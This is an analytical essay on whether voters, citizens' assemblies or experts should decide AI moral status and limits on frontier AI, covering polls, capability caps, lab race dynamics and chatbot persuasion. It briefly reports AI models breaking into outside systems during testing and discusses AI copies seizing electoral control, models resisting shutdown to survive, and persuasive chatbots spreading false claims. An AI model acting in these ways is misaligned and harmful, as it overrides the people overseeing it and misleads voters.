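AI systems, the possible victims of a vote on AI status, can't take part in it. Unlike embryos or octopuses, they can talk, but developers train models on what to say about their own feelings, so what a model says about them is weak evidence either way. Going to court on behalf of AI systems may also fail. An animal rights group challenged Utah's law on personhood in January 2025, and a judge dismissed the case that May as unsuitable for a court to decide, without ruling on the group's main arguments.

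Companies and voters would both gain financially if a popular vote decided that AI systems have no moral status. Caviola argues that companies stand to make trillions of dollars if they own AI workers, and much less if those workers own themselves, and that customers won't want to pay more to avoid AI suffering. People who use cheap AI assistants therefore have a financial motive to believe that the assistants feel nothing.

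This may matter less when people vote than when they shop, as Californians' votes on eggs suggest. Some voters would even gain from a "yes" vote. If the law limited how firms used AI systems, AI labour would cost more, which would help people who compete with it for work. They might vote for AI rights without believing that AI systems feel anything.

AI companions could push voters in the same direction. Millions of people already talk to them, and some say they are in love with one. Caviola expects such people to become convinced that their companions deserve protection, whether or not the companions feel anything. The companies that sell companions have a motive to encourage this belief, because seeming to have feelings helps a companion keep customers. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has suggested that developers avoid building systems whose moral status is unclear, according to Mises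 Wire, which doubts that regulators could resist industry pressure for long.

Voters' greed and affection probably wouldn't cancel out and lead them to a roughly accurate judgment, because the two apply to different systems. Caviola points out that people would care about the AI systems they talk to, but hardly about those that sort documents or test code in the background. He compares this with people who love their pets and eat meat from factory farms. A vote could protect a charming companion that feels nothing and ignore a background system that suffers.

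Mises Wire also predicts that beliefs about AI status will become signs of party loyalty, since voters who break with the party line may lose friends. The Institute for Law and AI did find liberals more willing than conservatives to call sentient AI a person. But legislators from both parties have voted for the bans, so the issue doesn't yet divide them much.

### If status brought votes

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have raised a problem that arises if voters say "yes". If a country grants the vote to an AI system, the system's owner could create more voters by copying it. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 copies and doubles the number every week. After 18 weeks there would be about 262 million, more than the number of eligible American voters. The company, or the copies themselves if they acted together, would then control every election, including any later vote on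 taking away the AI systems' right to vote.

Changing how votes are counted doesn't easily solve the problem. A state could give all copies of one model a single shared vote, but a developer could retrain each copy slightly and present it as a new individual. The state could instead cap AI systems' total share of votes at, say, 10%. That would protect humans, but it gives up the principle of equal votes, which is the main reason for holding a popular vote.

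Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that some AI systems might be "super-beneficiaries", able to get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. If everyone's wellbeing counts equally, such systems would have a claim to most of the world's resources, even if they could not vote.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) conclude that granting AI almost any right would start a slide towards disempowering humans. They doubt that current systems are conscious, and argue that even a conscious one would lack the unified, lasting self that human personhood depends on, partly because many instances run at once. They also warn that AI could acquire rights indirectly. Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run by itself, and that would hold property and sign contracts. The laws in Idaho and Utah wouldn't clearly prevent this, because they don't change companies'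 legal personhood.

Children and foreign tourists have moral status and strong legal protection but no vote, which is a good reason to doubt that every right leads to the others. Animals have some protection and no political power. A law could ban cruelty to AI systems and still forbid them to vote or own property. AI Frontiers favours such narrow rules, and notes that some scholars want AI agents to own property so that the agents can be fined. Hoel and Aguirre would answer that a powerful AI system could use property to gain control.

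The wording of a ballot measure would therefore matter a great deal. If voters thought that recognising AI suffering meant giving AI the vote, many would have good reason to vote "no" even if they were sure the suffering was real. But separating the two would leave the original problem in place, because AI systems would have interests that count but no say in how much they count.

### Experts first, then citizens

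In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch, who led the British review of sentience in octopuses and crabs, proposes instead that experts assess the evidence on such questions and panels of citizens chosen by lot decide what to do about it.

The experts ask two questions that are easier than whether a system is sentient, which they don't have to agree on. The first is whether there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The second is whether there is enough evidence to say what might harm the system and to design precautions. If both answers are yes, Birch calls the system a sentience candidate. If the evidence is too thin but more research could change that, the system becomes a priority for investigation.

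A citizens' panel then considers possible precautions for the candidate. Its members hear from the experts, but they don't vote on the science. They decide whether a precaution is proportionate, which for Birch means that it is acceptable in principle, reduces the risk enough, goes no further than necessary, and fits with how society treats comparable risks.

Experts might, for example, name a type of AI companion as a candidate because long abusive conversations put it into an internal state resembling distress. The panel might then compare doing nothing, letting the companion end such conversations, and banning its sale. Letting it end them would affect users very little and might prevent real suffering, so the panel could well choose that option without agreeing on whether the companion feels anything, much as the Irish assembly compromised on abortion.

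Panel members have better reason to think carefully than voters do because each member's vote is more likely to decide the outcome. If everyone else voted by tossing a coin, one member of a 99-person panel would decide the outcome about 8% of the time, roughly a hundred times as often as one voter in an electorate of a million.

However, the experts also have to make a value judgment, because no experiment can determine how likely sentience must be to count as a realistic possibility. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long have argued that a one in a thousand chance is enough to matter morally. Some existing systems might already meet that threshold, whereas a threshold of 10% might exclude all of them. The citizens' panel meets only if the experts find that sentience is a realistic possibility, so the experts make much of the decision before any citizen takes part.

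Birch's second question may be an even bigger obstacle for AI. Boiling is easy to identify as a likely harm to a lobster, but nobody knows whether deletion, retraining or a dull task would be bad for a language model, or whether anything would be. An AI system could have a realistic chance of being sentient and still not become a candidate because no one could say what to protect it from.

The framework also assumes that moral status depends on the capacity to feel. Claggett disagrees, and many other Americans apparently do too, since only a third were willing to call AI a person after being told to assume that it could feel pleasure and pain. A panel member who believes that only humans count will find every precaution disproportionate. Birch replies that people of almost all religions and philosophies accept a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering. The finding that people oppose most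 AI rights but favor protection from cruelty gives his reply some support, though the panel may still not agree on anything that costs money.

Choosing people by lot keeps lobbyists from packing the panel, but it can't remove an interest that nearly everybody shares, since all the members would be human and most would use AI. People could also dispute the choice of experts, as they did with the Irish assembly on abortion. Many of the people who understand these systems best work for the companies that sell them.

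### What companies decide in the meantime

While states argue about personhood, developers are deciding how to treat their models. In 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and promised to preserve every model it releases to the public. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective from 12 November. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

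Anthropic's rule restricts conduct without declaring what an AI system is, much like Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research. It is close to the one protection that survey respondents didn't oppose, so voters might well have approved it. But it binds Anthropic's customers and hardly restricts Anthropic, which can change it at any time. If Claude can be harmed at all, the company's own training and testing could do more harm than a rude user, and Anthropic alone decides how it trains and tests Claude.

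Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In a 2025 essay he warned that systems that merely seem conscious would lead people to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, and he urged developers not to build them. He has since called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, 2026).

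Even people who think AI might be sentient should take the argument about control seriously, because a model that had learned to value its own survival could have a reason to resist being switched off. But that argument is about what developers teach a model, and a ban on users tormenting models doesn't require teaching them anything. The two aren't completely separate, since models learn from public text, which now includes news stories about the ban.

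Both companies have an interest in the answer. Microsoft sells AI labour and would lose money if the law limited how it could use its models. Anthropic may benefit from looking conscientious, and The Regulatory Review notes that some critics see talk of uncertain consciousness as a way for companies to deflect oversight. The companies also shape the evidence that voters would use, because each decides how its models answer when asked whether they can feel. Voters could get "no" from one company's model and "nobody knows" from another's.

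## Proposals to let the public set limits on frontier AI

No electorate has yet voted on how capable AI systems may become, but the best-known call for a ban makes public support a condition for lifting it. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns about risks from powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed the statement in late 2025. The signatories include Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey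 Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

### What would count as public buy-in

The two conditions sensibly leave scientists to judge whether anyone can build superintelligence safely and the public to decide whether it wants superintelligence at all. Either group could keep the ban in place. But the one-sentence statement includes no way to measure buy-in. The test might be a majority in opinion polls, the election of a government that had promised to lift the ban, or a popular vote. "Strong" could mean 51% or 67%, and it's unclear which countries' people would have to agree.

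The signatures are weak evidence of public opinion, because a petition counts only supporters. Initiative campaigns also collect signatures, but the whole electorate can then vote on the proposal.

If a government held a popular vote to test public buy-in for lifting the ban, the ban would already be in force, so uncertain voters who chose "no" would be keeping it, as uncertain voters may have kept Austria's reactor closed. Supporters of a ban would therefore do best if a legislature imposed it and voters decided when to end it.

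A panel of citizens could also judge whether the public had bought in. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council that would include 100 people from across the United States, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose among model constitutions, but a similar council could decide whether to lift a ban. But its decision would show what well-informed people might accept, whereas "buy-in" sounds more like what the actual public accepts.

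### What the polls asked

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five recent national polls in which between 55% and 77% of Americans favoured slower AI development. The table adds a Wall Street Journal poll cited in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) and a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

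| Poll (all 2026) | Subject of the question | Share wanting less or slower AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Is the "use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly? | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated"? | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) | Not published | Not published |
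| AP-NORC, September | Is AI in the US developing too fast? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| Wall Street Journal | A pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow for safeguards | 63% | – | – |
| Bryson Gillette, September | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% opposed | – | – |

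The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart and both offered four answers, from stopping to speeding up, yet their results differ by 22 points, far more than chance would produce. This is probably because Quinnipiac asked about slowing down until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, which is hard to oppose, while CBS asked only about speed.

A ballot would not usually let voters choose between stopping and slowing down. If the only proposal were a complete halt, and everyone who told the pollsters "stop" voted for it, it would still need about 43% of the people who wanted to slow down in order to pass, on Quinnipiac's figures, or 88% of them on the CBS figures. A pause with a condition for ending it would therefore be much more likely to pass than a ban, as in the Swiss nuclear votes of 1990.

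A poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute found 64% agreement with the institute's position and 5% support for the status quo, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Although the institute wants the ban, its result is close to those of the other polls. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, warns that polls give only broad indicators of how the public would judge particular proposals.

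The poll results by party are one of the better arguments for a popular vote on AI limits. In three of the four polls that published them, most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, while President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Republicans who disagree with him about AI may still prefer his party for other reasons, and they cannot express both views in an election.

### California's AI initiatives

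California is the most obvious place to hold a vote on limits to frontier AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there and citizens can put laws on the ballot. Campaigners proposed several AI measures for November 2026, but the best-known ones concerned children and corporate structure, not limits on AI capability.

In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, proposed a California ballot initiative with strict rules for chatbots that children use. OpenAI filed a less restrictive measure in December. If two conflicting initiatives both pass in California, the one with more "yes" votes prevails, so a company can sometimes defeat a strict measure by offering voters a milder one. In January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals. They then turned to the legislature, and the measure never reached the ballot. Another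 proposal, which would have let the state review and reverse OpenAI's change of corporate structure, also failed to qualify.

An initiative can influence the law without a vote. California allows campaigners to withdraw a measure before it formally qualifies for the ballot, and in 2018 the backers of a privacy initiative withdrew it after the legislature passed a privacy law. Campaigners for limits on AI could also use the threat of a vote. But campaigners, legislators and companies would negotiate the terms, which isn't what people usually mean by letting the public decide.

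### Pacing as a stag hunt

A vote in one state or country would also leave its companies worrying about rivals elsewhere. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, start from that worry in their September 2026 proposal for a global citizens' assembly. Earlier that month Amodei had called for a slower pace of development, and Altman agreed within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to support an international slowdown. The companies did not slow down, because none of them can safely do so alone. The American and Chinese governments have the same problem with each other, and companies cite the fear of China to argue against limits at home.

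Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will leave too.

The table below shows a version with two AI labs. The numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to Lab A, and the second is its value to Lab B.

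| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B slows down, Lab A does better by slowing down too (4 instead of 3). If Lab B races, Lab A does better by racing (2 instead of 0). Suppose Lab A thinks Lab B will slow down with probability *p*. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* on average to Lab A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Lab A should slow down only if *p* is more than two-thirds. The problem gets worse with more labs. If there are five, and one lab racing is enough to ruin the slowdown, each lab needs the other four to hold back. Even if each of the four is 90% likely to do so, the chance that they all do is only about 66%.

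If outside inspectors could detect a rival's racing early enough for Lab A to catch up, being left behind might be worth 1.5 to Lab A instead of 0. It would then make sense for Lab A to slow down whenever *p* is above one-third. The labs would need much less trust in each other, and nobody would have to force them to slow down.

The argument assumes that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each lab would do better by racing whatever the other did, and inspection would only confirm that everybody was racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which usually takes penalties to solve. Landemore and Tang think a lead is worth less because it is temporary and might end in ruin for everyone, including the leader. Trump evidently disagrees, having told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix reports. Better evidence about the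 dangers could make a shared slowdown worth more than a lead to both sides, so much depends on whether the leaders of both countries come to believe that evidence.

### A witness that both sides trust

Besides verification, Landemore and Tang want a witness that all parties find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the labs engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival company has limited reason to trust the evaluators' findings, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of labs and governments.

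An assembly of ordinary people would have to rely on technical inspectors to examine training runs, so its credibility would depend on whether it could appoint those inspectors and decide what they should look for.

Past assemblies offer working models for choosing the members. *Communal AI for a Plural World* (Tang, 2025) describes how organisers of an assembly on deepfake fraud in Taiwan sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers, then picked 447 respondents who matched the population by characteristics such as occupation, gender and location. The method is cheap, but people who volunteer after a text message are probably more interested in the subject than the general population. For the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change, organisers used a lottery to pick 100 points on the map, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen, and local groups recruited people near each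 one.

If a world assembly had 100 members in proportion to population, about 17 would come from China, about 18 from India and four from the United States. That is fair to individuals, but the US government would be reluctant to let a body with four American members limit US companies. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to contradict their governments.

In an earlier plan, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore explained how such a process might bind anyone. The plan has three stages. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and never do, which could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, countries would hold citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

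The result would be binding in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could invoke it, and a country that ignored it might lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. Landemore admits many signatories violate the Declaration every day. The threat of losing chip deals would work better against Europe than against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips. Companies would face only the pressure their own governments chose to apply.

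The first stage, a chatbot consultation, would also depend on the companies whose products the public might want to limit. Landemore acknowledges this and cites an *Economist* comparison of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Those biases could enter the draft before anyone had discussed it. Landemore includes the chatbot consultation because it is fast, and would prefer the slower stages if there were time.

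Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that many people in AI want "a version of democracy that gets rid of the politics". This is a fair worry about assemblies, which disband after making recommendations that nobody has campaigned for or will lose an election over. The Irish Citizens' Assembly succeeded partly because parties and campaigners then fought over its proposals and voters decided on them. A global assembly would have no world parliament or electorate to do the same.

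The United Nations has the closest thing to a process for letting the public set limits on frontier AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to add citizens' deliberation to such international processes. Smaller efforts already exist, including a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and panels in Utah (Tech Policy Press, *Toward Representative AI Governance*).

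### Limits designed by the companies

AI companies have also started to propose limits of their own. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits, with perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better.

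OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small changes in the measure can accompany large changes in what a model can do.

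Under Pachocki's plan, labs would not cross a first limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks.

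Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures. He pointed out that each lab tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.80 at one company does not mean the same as 0.80 at another. He also argued that a cap on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, about 0.904. But they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, because OpenAI improved o1 after the stage that the loss measures.

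Kaplan supports having evaluators work inside the labs. In October Anthropic said it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This is better than having no outside evaluators, but Landemore and Tang think this arrangement would not reassure a rival.

*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) proposes that the law go beyond rules on releasing models to the public, with policymakers overseeing the writing of scientific protocols for AI research. Release rules would not have prevented the incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into outside companies' and governments' systems while developers were still testing them.

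Congress has considered a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated. It would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither bill would set a maximum level of capability.

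Experts can revise a limit within weeks if a measure turns out to be bad, as the quick exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan suggests. But these experts work for companies that a cap would affect differently, and a cap tends to protect whichever company is ahead when it starts. An agreement among competitors about what not to build might also breach antitrust law. A legislature or an electorate could solve the antitrust problem by making the limit a law.

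### A capability cap on the ballot

If Pachocki's measure went straight onto a ballot paper, the question might look like this:

> Shall the law forbid any company to train an AI model with a loss below 0.70 on a standard text-prediction test, until voters approve a lower limit?

Most voters would not know what a loss of 0.70 means, but they could follow the advice of people they trust. The more serious problems would remain even if every voter were an expert.

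**Companies could get around the measure.** A company could stop at a loss of 0.71 and make the model far more capable through reinforcement learning, as Kaplan predicts. There is also no standard test. If each company used its own code, it could choose code that is harder to predict, which would make its models appear weaker. If the test were public, its text would end up in training data, and models would appear stronger because they had memorized it.

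**The threshold would go out of date.** OpenAI's loss fell by 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the first models to solve open problems. If that took about four years, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year. At that rate, a limit of 0.70 drafted when the best model was at 0.76 would be reached in about a year. A campaign can take longer than that to collect signatures and reach the ballot, and by then the proposed law might forbid models that millions of people already use.

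A limit on training computation is easier for outsiders to check, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models it covers. But a fixed limit becomes less strict over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. On that trend, after two years developers could use the permitted amount to build a model that would originally have needed eight times as much. After four years, a normal length of time for a Swiss initiative, they could build one that would have needed 64 times as much.

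**A vote in one country would not bind laboratories in another.** California cannot regulate farms in other states, so it banned the sale of pork from any farm that broke its rules. A sales ban could work for AI products too, but it would not stop a foreign company from training a dangerous model and using it only inside its own laboratories. The incidents that MacCarthy and Beier describe happened before any sale.

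### Voters set the aim, an agency sets the measure

Supporters of popular votes can reply that nobody should put a technical threshold on a ballot. Voters could choose the aim and leave the measurement to officials:

> Shall the law forbid companies to develop AI systems more capable than those now in use until an independent agency finds that people can keep control of them?

California's voters did something similar with Proposition 65 in 1986. They required businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects, and left the state to maintain the list, which now has about 900 chemicals. The list has stayed up to date for 40 years without further votes. But businesses have put warnings on so many products and buildings that many people ignore them, so a ballot measure can stay in force and still achieve less than voters hoped.

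*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* makes a similar case for assemblies. In an emergency there may be no time to consult anyone, but an assembly could set limits on officials' actions in advance, and citizens could review afterwards whether officials had kept to them.

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, once helped set limits on genetic research. In 1976 the city council paused the riskier kinds of research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, after Harvard planned a laboratory for it. The city asked a board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a fuel-oil dealer, to examine the risks. After months of hearings the board recommended that the research go ahead with safeguards stricter than the federal ones, and the council agreed. The board could use a scale on which federal scientists had already graded laboratories by how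 well they contained organisms, but there is no equally accepted scale for AI.

Under the second ballot question, the agency would have to decide how sure it must be that people can keep control. That is a value judgement about risk, and voters would have left it to the agency without saying how much risk they would accept. They could set a maximum chance of disaster, say one in a thousand, but nobody can measure the chance that precisely. The president would also probably appoint the head of the agency, and a president who opposed the limit could choose somebody who would lift it quickly. Requiring a second popular vote to lift the limit would prevent that, but it would add delay if the technology turned out to be safe.

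An agency doesn't solve the problem of foreign laboratories either, but the law could delay a cap until other named countries had adopted one and admitted inspectors. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact has a similar condition. American states that join it promise to change how they award their presidential electors, but only once states with a majority of electors have joined. Under a conditional cap, no country would risk the payoff of 0 in the stag hunt, so voters who fear losing to China could support the measure, though it might never take effect.

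### Oregon's citizen panels

Voters would have a lot to learn even for the simpler question. Oregon has tried to help voters understand ballot measures since 2010 with its Citizens' Initiative Review. Organisers choose 20 to 24 voters by lot, balanced by characteristics such as age, party and region. The panel spends about four or five days on a single measure and questions both campaigns and independent experts. It then writes one page with the most important facts and the best arguments on each side, which the state prints in the pamphlet it mails to voters.

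One of the first panels examined Measure 73, which imposed longer mandatory sentences for some repeat sex offences and drunk driving. The panel opposed it 21 to 3. In an experiment by John Gastil, who studies political deliberation at Pennsylvania State University, and his colleagues, Oregon voters who read the panel's page before giving their opinion were much less likely to support the measure than those who did not. Measure 73 still passed with 57% of the vote, presumably in part because fewer than half of voters knew about the review. If 40% of voters read such a page and one in five of them changed their minds, the yes vote would shift by at most eight percentage points.

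The panels seem to improve voters' knowledge as well as change their votes. *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning* (Már and Gastil, 2020) found in survey experiments that reading a panel's page made people's beliefs about a measure more accurate, even when the facts were awkward for their party or values. This is stronger evidence than exists for the Irish assembly, because the researchers chose at random who would read the page. But the effect may be smaller in a real vote, because most voters only skim a pamphlet.

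A panel on an AI cap could learn enough in five days to tell voters that companies measure loss on different tests, that a cap on loss leaves out later training, and that the measure would not apply abroad. It could not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because the experts would disagree and 24 residents would have no good way to decide between them. The panel would also cost money, and Oregon's reviews have depended on donations.

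### AI in the campaign

Campaigners could use AI to argue with voters one at a time. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before the 2024 American election by having participants talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was around ten points. The study also found large effects on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. This result is the most relevant to public votes on AI, since people usually have weaker opinions on ballot measures than on presidential candidates.

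*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made chatbots up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

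These results weaken one argument in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*. Its author, David Altman, a political scientist in Chile, fears that AI will write a different message for each voter, such as a warning about pensions for a retiree and one about the environment for a young activist. But the British experiment found that tailoring messages to individuals made little difference. The greater danger seems to be that a campaign can cheaply produce many claims that sound well informed. Altman's worry about private conversations still applies, since opponents can't answer a false claim they never see.

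The experiments probably overstate what a campaign could achieve, because the researchers recruited people to talk to the chatbots, whereas a campaign has to persuade voters to start a conversation. However, people who already use a chatbot every day might ask it how to vote, and the company that owns the chatbot controls the training that makes it persuasive.

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to one count reported by Nieman Lab. AI companies and their investors have become large political donors. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state regulation, raised $125 million in 2025 from donors who included Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

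AI companies could spend without limit on a ballot measure, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that states may not stop companies from doing so. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on a California initiative that let them keep treating drivers as contractors, and it passed with almost 59% of the vote. Heavy spending doesn't always win, and the insurers lost in 1988 despite theirs. But AI companies could afford to spend far more than the insurers did, and they disagree with each other, so industry money might fund expensive campaigns on both sides.

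Altman also expects AI to multiply the number of initiatives. A language model can now do much of the work of drafting a legally sound proposal, which used to require lawyers and so kept out groups without money or expertise. AI can direct volunteers to the streets where people are most likely to sign, and fake accounts can make a petition look more popular than it is. Altman calls the result a "permanent plebiscite". Signatures are still an obstacle in places like California, where campaigns usually pay people to collect them on paper, so AI may cut the cost of writing an initiative much more than the cost of qualifying one.

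His remedies include labels on AI-generated political material, penalties for organisations that use AI to fake public support, and a compulsory period of public debate between an initiative qualifying and the vote. Labels would probably do little about chatbots, since people in the experiments could be persuaded by a system they knew was AI. The debate period would give opponents time to correct false claims and leave room for a panel like Oregon's. It would also make a numerical cap even more out of date by the vote, though the delay would affect a question about the aim much less.
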